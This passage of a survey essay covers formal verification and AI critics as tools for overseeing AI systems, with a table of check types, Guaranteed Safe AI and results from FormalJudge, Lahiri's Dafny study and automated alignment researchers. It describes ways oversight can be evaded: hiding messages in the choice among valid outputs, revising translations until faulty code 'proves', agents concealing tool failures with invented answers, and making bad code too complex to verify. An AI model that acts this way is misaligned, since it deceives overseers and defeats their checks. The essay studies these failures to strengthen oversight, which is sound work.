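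The scale is stricter here than it needs to be. It treats independence as all or nothing, but measurements of AI models show that their errors overlap only in part, so a second model can catch some of the first one's mistakes. The scale also ignores accuracy, so a judge that is right 99 percent of the time gets the same L0 as one that guesses. A judge's measured error rate on similar statements is at least as important as its level when deciding how far to rely on it.

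The scale helps identify passes that seem more authoritative than they are. In OpenAI's earlier release, the file listing the twelve results gives their review status as "agent-reviewed". The kernel's check of those proofs is as strong as its check of any others, but only an AI agent had approved the match between the statements and the paper. An expert could check that match independently of the models by reading the twelve statements and their definitions, without reading the proofs.

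## Using these checks to oversee AI systems

An overseer may want to know whether an AI system's proof is right, whether its code is safe to run, or whether the system did any harm during a task. A sound check can settle such a question only if someone can state exactly what counts as correct and the checking program can get all the evidence it needs. The table compares seven cases.

| Question | Specification | Best available check | Left to judgement |
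|---|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | A formal statement | A proof checker | Whether the statement is faithful |
| Does this routine sort a list? | The output is in order and has the same items as the input | A program verifier | Whether this is the order the user wanted |
| Is this program memory-safe? | It never uses memory outside the areas assigned to it | A program verifier, or a compiler that enforces the rule | Whether any exempted code is safe |
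| Did this database change preserve the data? | Every customer and balance is the same before and after | An exact comparison of the two versions | Whether anything else should have stayed the same |
| Is this medical recommendation right? | Dose limits and recorded allergies only | A program for those rules, clinicians and critics for the rest | Whether the treatment suits the patient |
| Is this research plan worth funding? | Budget and deadline only | Experts and critics | Almost everything |
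| Did this agent do nothing harmful? | A list of forbidden actions | A program that blocks those actions or searches the agent's log for them | What counts as harm, and effects the log does not show |

Even an exact specification can omit an obvious requirement. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets it. This is why the table also requires the output to contain the same items as the input.

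A program can check only part of the medical recommendation. It can compare the proposed dose with the maximum and search the patient's record for an allergy, so a clinician doesn't have to look for those mistakes. But a drug can pass both checks and still be wrong for the patient's illness.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on AI agents that handle bookings and orders, reports that existing tools can soundly check the details of an action against a company's rules. But about two thirds of the requirements in one benchmark for airline agents concern procedure, such as getting the customer's consent before booking. A program can confirm that the customer sent a message first, but a person or a model has to interpret the conversation to decide whether "fine, whatever" meant yes to that particular booking.

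To verify that an agent did nothing harmful, an overseer would have to check everything its actions affected, including things no log records. The overseer can check a narrower claim instead, such as that the agent sent no email outside the company. A program between the agent and its email account can guarantee this by blocking such messages, whatever the agent is trying to do. The agent could still do harm by emailing someone inside the company.

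### The case for formal proof as oversight

People can't follow every step of an AI system's reasoning if the system writes faster than they can read. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that they don't have to, because they can check the question and let a verifier check the answer.

The saving depends on the length of the question, which ranged from one line for Fermat's Last Theorem to about 5,600 lines for the classification of finite simple groups. Miranda accepts that people must understand the formal statement, and that some true statements have no proof. An overseer also can't use a specification until somebody has written it, even if he is right to suggest that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed mathematically.

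*Scalable formal oversight* is Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono's term for a range of methods that use formal checks to control AI systems nobody fully trusts. Max von Hippel gives an example in *Proofs, Not Prayers*. A user asks an AI system for a calculator app and requires a proof that the app has no vulnerabilities or unintended behavior. A proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof. The check doesn't depend on the system's motives or on how its neural network works, so the same checker can work for a weak model and a much stronger one. Von Hippel also includes programs that enforce access rules while an agent is running. He acknowledges that none of this would stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon.

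*Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends the idea beyond software. Nora Ammann's defense of the approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that, according to the world model, a proposed output meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

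Suppose an AI system plans how much electricity each power station should produce. The world model predicts the load on every line, the specification forbids overloads, and the plan takes effect only if the verifier accepts it. Engineers can inspect the model and the specification even if they can't understand how the system found the plan. Organizations that don't trust each other could also agree on a specification and check the proofs independently.

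A capable system might still use its choice among acceptable outputs to send a hidden message. If 1,024 timetables meet all the requirements, choosing one of them can convey ten bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the output is the only acceptable one, so the system can either give it or decline to answer. Where this is impractical, the overseer can at least limit how much information the choice can convey.

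### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, and that we have no complete symbolic description of the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It could rule out certain bugs but couldn't guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

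Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be much harder. According to Dickson, a precise prediction would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating it would also require detailed data about its starting state. Even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine, a buyer would have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

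Ammann replies that a model can be right without being precise. A prediction that a system's temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be reliable even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The model has to include every outcome that could happen, but it may also include some that could not. Formal methods researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*. A proof that every outcome in the model is safe also covers the real one.

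For viruses, Ammann suggests comparing each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect a person, so nobody has to simulate a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it gives up completeness to keep soundness. It would not cover every kind of harm, because, as Dickson points out, someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells without a virus.

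An overapproximation can also be too broad to be useful. A model that allows any temperature from absolute zero to a million degrees is almost certainly sound, but it can't be used to show that anything is safe. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ammann's reply called it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biology alone would take something like a thousand years of progress. Ammann agrees that the full plan for viruses is beyond current capabilities but expects AI to help people build the models much faster. Nobody has yet demonstrated a useful sound model for a problem of this kind, so for now the critics' argument is stronger.

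Critics of these proposals have a weaker case against narrower guarantees. A commenter on Dickson's article objected that the proposals included machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, a much easier goal than proving that any DNA sequence is harmless. Ammann excludes some applications, including chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. She considers electrical grids and supply chains more suitable, since people already understand them well enough to model them.

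Monitoring is useful even when a system has a real guarantee, though the LessWrong commenter also argued that it would be unnecessary. The guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal when that model is wrong. According to the University of York, an autonomous system on the road has to keep checking whether the assumptions behind its safety case still hold, for example when visibility gets worse.

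Ammann describes an arrangement that pairs an advanced AI controller with a simpler, trusted backup. The verifier checks a couple of steps ahead to confirm that the backup could still bring the system to safety. If it can't confirm this, the backup takes over. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will be safe indefinitely. Errors in the model still matter, but they have less time to build up.

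### Valid proofs about the wrong program

Proofs can mislead even about ordinary software. A Python program, for example, usually has to be translated into another language before a verifier can check it, and the result applies only to the translation. To measure this risk, Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, collected 103 correct Python programs and 103 faulty ones, each with a property it should satisfy. An AI agent had to express each problem in Dafny and prove that the property held.

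With no restrictions on how it worked, the agent "proved" 98 percent of the correct programs and 98 percent of the faulty ones, and Dafny accepted every proof. As with automatic formalization in Lean, an agent that can revise the translation until a proof succeeds may end up proving something other than the original claim. Dafny was sound for the files it received, but the process as a whole did not distinguish correct programs from faulty ones.

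Lahiri's own method divides the work into stages. The steps that translate the program are "goal-blind", so they cannot be tailored to the proof, and further checks stop the agent from changing the translation afterwards. With these restrictions, Dafny proved 70 percent of the correct programs, and about 94 percent of the programs it proved were correct. I calculate from these figures that it still accepted about five of the 103 faulty programs. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong assumptions about which inputs a program had to handle.

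A verifier can also make two models' work look more independent than it is. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one model wrote a formal specification from a text, and another was supposed to write code from the same text without using that specification. If the code met the specification, this would be some evidence that both models had understood the text correctly. In one case, the second model's code called the first model's specification. The code would have passed Dafny's check, but that would not have been evidence that either model had understood the text correctly.

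### A solver that checks an agent's record

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check whether an agent behaved acceptably, a task usually given to an AI critic. In the paper's simplest example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that leaves New York on March 15 and arrives on March 16, and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15.

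The system turns this record into facts, including a total cost of $750, an arrival date of March 16 and a check-in date of March 15. It then applies two rules:

- The total cost must be no more than the budget. This passes, because 750 ≤ 800.
- If there is a flight, the check-in date must be no earlier than the arrival date. This fails, because March 15 is before March 16.

Both rules have to pass, so the system rejects the trip. Most of the steps that lead to this verdict are not sound:

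| Step | Component | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which facts and rules the request requires | Language model | AI critic |
| Read costs, dates and other labelled fields | Ordinary program | Mechanical |
| Answer yes-or-no questions about the rest of the record | Language model | AI critic |
| Write the rules in Dafny | Language model | AI critic |
| Apply the rules to the facts | Dafny and the solver Z3 | Sound |

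The example contains a mistranslation. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the arrival day, but the rule only requires it to start no earlier than that. The solver, applying the rule correctly, would accept a booking from March 18, which would leave the traveller without a hotel for two nights.

To detect deception, the researchers chose the questions and rules in advance. In one test, an agent had to read a document on media ethics and summarize its three most contentious dilemmas. The tool for reading the file failed, and the agent invented three plausible dilemmas without mentioning the failure. The language model answered that a tool had failed, that the agent had produced a substantive answer, and that it had not disclosed a problem. One of the rules classifies that combination as deceptive. An AI critic that read the whole record and gave a single verdict called the agent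 honest.

The table shows how often each method agreed with the reference verdict, averaged over agents based on seven models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge in every column.

| Benchmark | Critic alone | Critic that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (harmful actions) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (following a user's requirements) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
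| Deceivers (hiding failures) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge did best for every agent on every benchmark, beating the critic alone by an average of about 17.7 percentage points. A judge model with 7 billion parameters detected deception by a model ten times its size with more than 90 percent accuracy, which offers some hope that weaker systems can oversee stronger ones.

How the benchmarks were labelled limits what these figures show. On the first two, the reference verdicts came from AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so the scores measure agreement with other critics, which may make the same mistakes. On Deceivers, the researchers deliberately broke the tools. The expected verdict was "deceptive" if the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure, which is almost exactly the rule FormalJudge applies. The high score shows that the model answered the narrow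 questions well, but it gives little information about forms of deception that the rules leave out.

It is also unclear how much the solver contributed. Zhou and colleagues argue that Dafny gives a guarantee that Python can't, but in their deception example, every fact is set to true or false before it reaches Dafny. Ordinary code would combine the same three values just as reliably. Their main results don't include a test of Python applying the same rules to the same facts. Splitting a broad judgement into narrow questions may explain most of the gain.

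The solver ignores the agent's explanations, so the researchers describe the design as immune to persuasion. But the language model has to read the agent's final message to decide whether the agent disclosed a problem, and a misleading message could affect that answer. Small error rates also add up over 15 questions, though many single errors would not change the verdict. In the VitaBench version, a language model also combines the results at the end, so the final step relies on a critic too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining errors come from the language models.

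### Dividing the work

A mixed system is easier to trust if critics search and a mechanical check makes the final decision. Lean-based proof search works this way, and *ActGov* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for rules about what an agent may do. A language model proposes the rules, and Z3 checks them for gaps and conflicts. If Z3 finds one, it returns a specific case that shows the problem, and the system revises the rules. An administrator reviews them before anyone deploys the agent, so the model cannot put a bad rule into use by itself.

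*Soteria* (2026) applies the same principle to plans. It verifies an agent's whole plan before the agent uses any tool, then monitors the agent and blocks actions that break the specification. People still have to validate the formal specifications, and the verification assumes that each tool behaves as described. If a tool described as reading a file also deletes it, a verified plan could destroy the data.

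A check also needs an "undecided" result. Because verifiers can fail to prove that a correct program is correct, Lahiri's system rejects a program only if it can prove that the program fails on a specific input. One example program is supposed to add 1 to every number in a list and return the average, but the faulty version adds 1 to the total instead. For the list 0, 0 it returns 1/2 when the right answer is 1, which anyone can confirm by running it. If the system can prove neither correctness nor failure, it leaves the question open.

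Lahiri's results show what this costs and what it gains:

| Method | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI critic | about 148 | about 58 | 0 |
| Staged proofs in Dafny | about 118 | about 10 | 78 |

The critic gave more right answers, but someone who relied on it would also have accepted almost six times as many wrong ones. A human reviewer can read the 78 unresolved programs instead of all 206. The overseer must not treat "unresolved" as a pass, because a system could then get bad code accepted by making it too complicated to verify.

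People are most useful where the specification is in doubt, because a solver can't determine what they want, but they may need help with this too. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied people reviewing changes to the rules that control who can access a cloud system. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39 percent of the time, which rose to 93 percent with a tool that described in readable terms which requests the rules would allow.

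The tool used a language model to simplify the formal description of the rules and an exact calculation to measure how closely the simplified version matched them. If the match was too poor, the tool showed the formal description instead. This let the model make the rules easier to read without requiring reviewers to trust its account.

Such help matters because writing specifications is still difficult. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for AI agents, finds that programs can now enforce formal rules on a running agent with only milliseconds of delay per rule. Translating requirements from ordinary language into those rules remains an open problem.

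### Tasks with and without measurable outcomes

Some oversight work has no exact specification, but people can measure its results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do safety research of this kind. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. The researchers chose these problems partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They left out work that is hard to supervise, where mistaken human judgements could let an agent's errors go unnoticed.

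Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so raising a model from 60 to 94 percent would score 85 percent. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any of them, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on one and neglecting the others.

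The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the best idea from human researchers closed 20 percent. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had submitted one.

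The checks behind these results were strong but not sound, because a benchmark score is an average over test cases and AI critics graded some of the answers. Another critic checked the agents' code for use of forbidden data. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the unseen benchmark, which protected it better than telling them not to look would have. Using a variety of tests also mattered, because when agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

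Agents can improve quickly at work like this because every attempt produces a score. Deciding which safety problem deserves attention has no comparable score, and on TASTE, which asks models to compare research proposals, most models did little better than guessing. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had earlier warned in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favor tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically, so their results can overstate what AI systems can do in practice.

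The same bias can affect oversight. A company can easily count how many of an agent's programs passed verification, but not how many of its research plans were misguided. If the company reports only what it can count, the agent's record may look excellent while its least reliable work goes unexamined. As with a panel of critics, people can guard against this by reviewing a random sample of the open-ended work.
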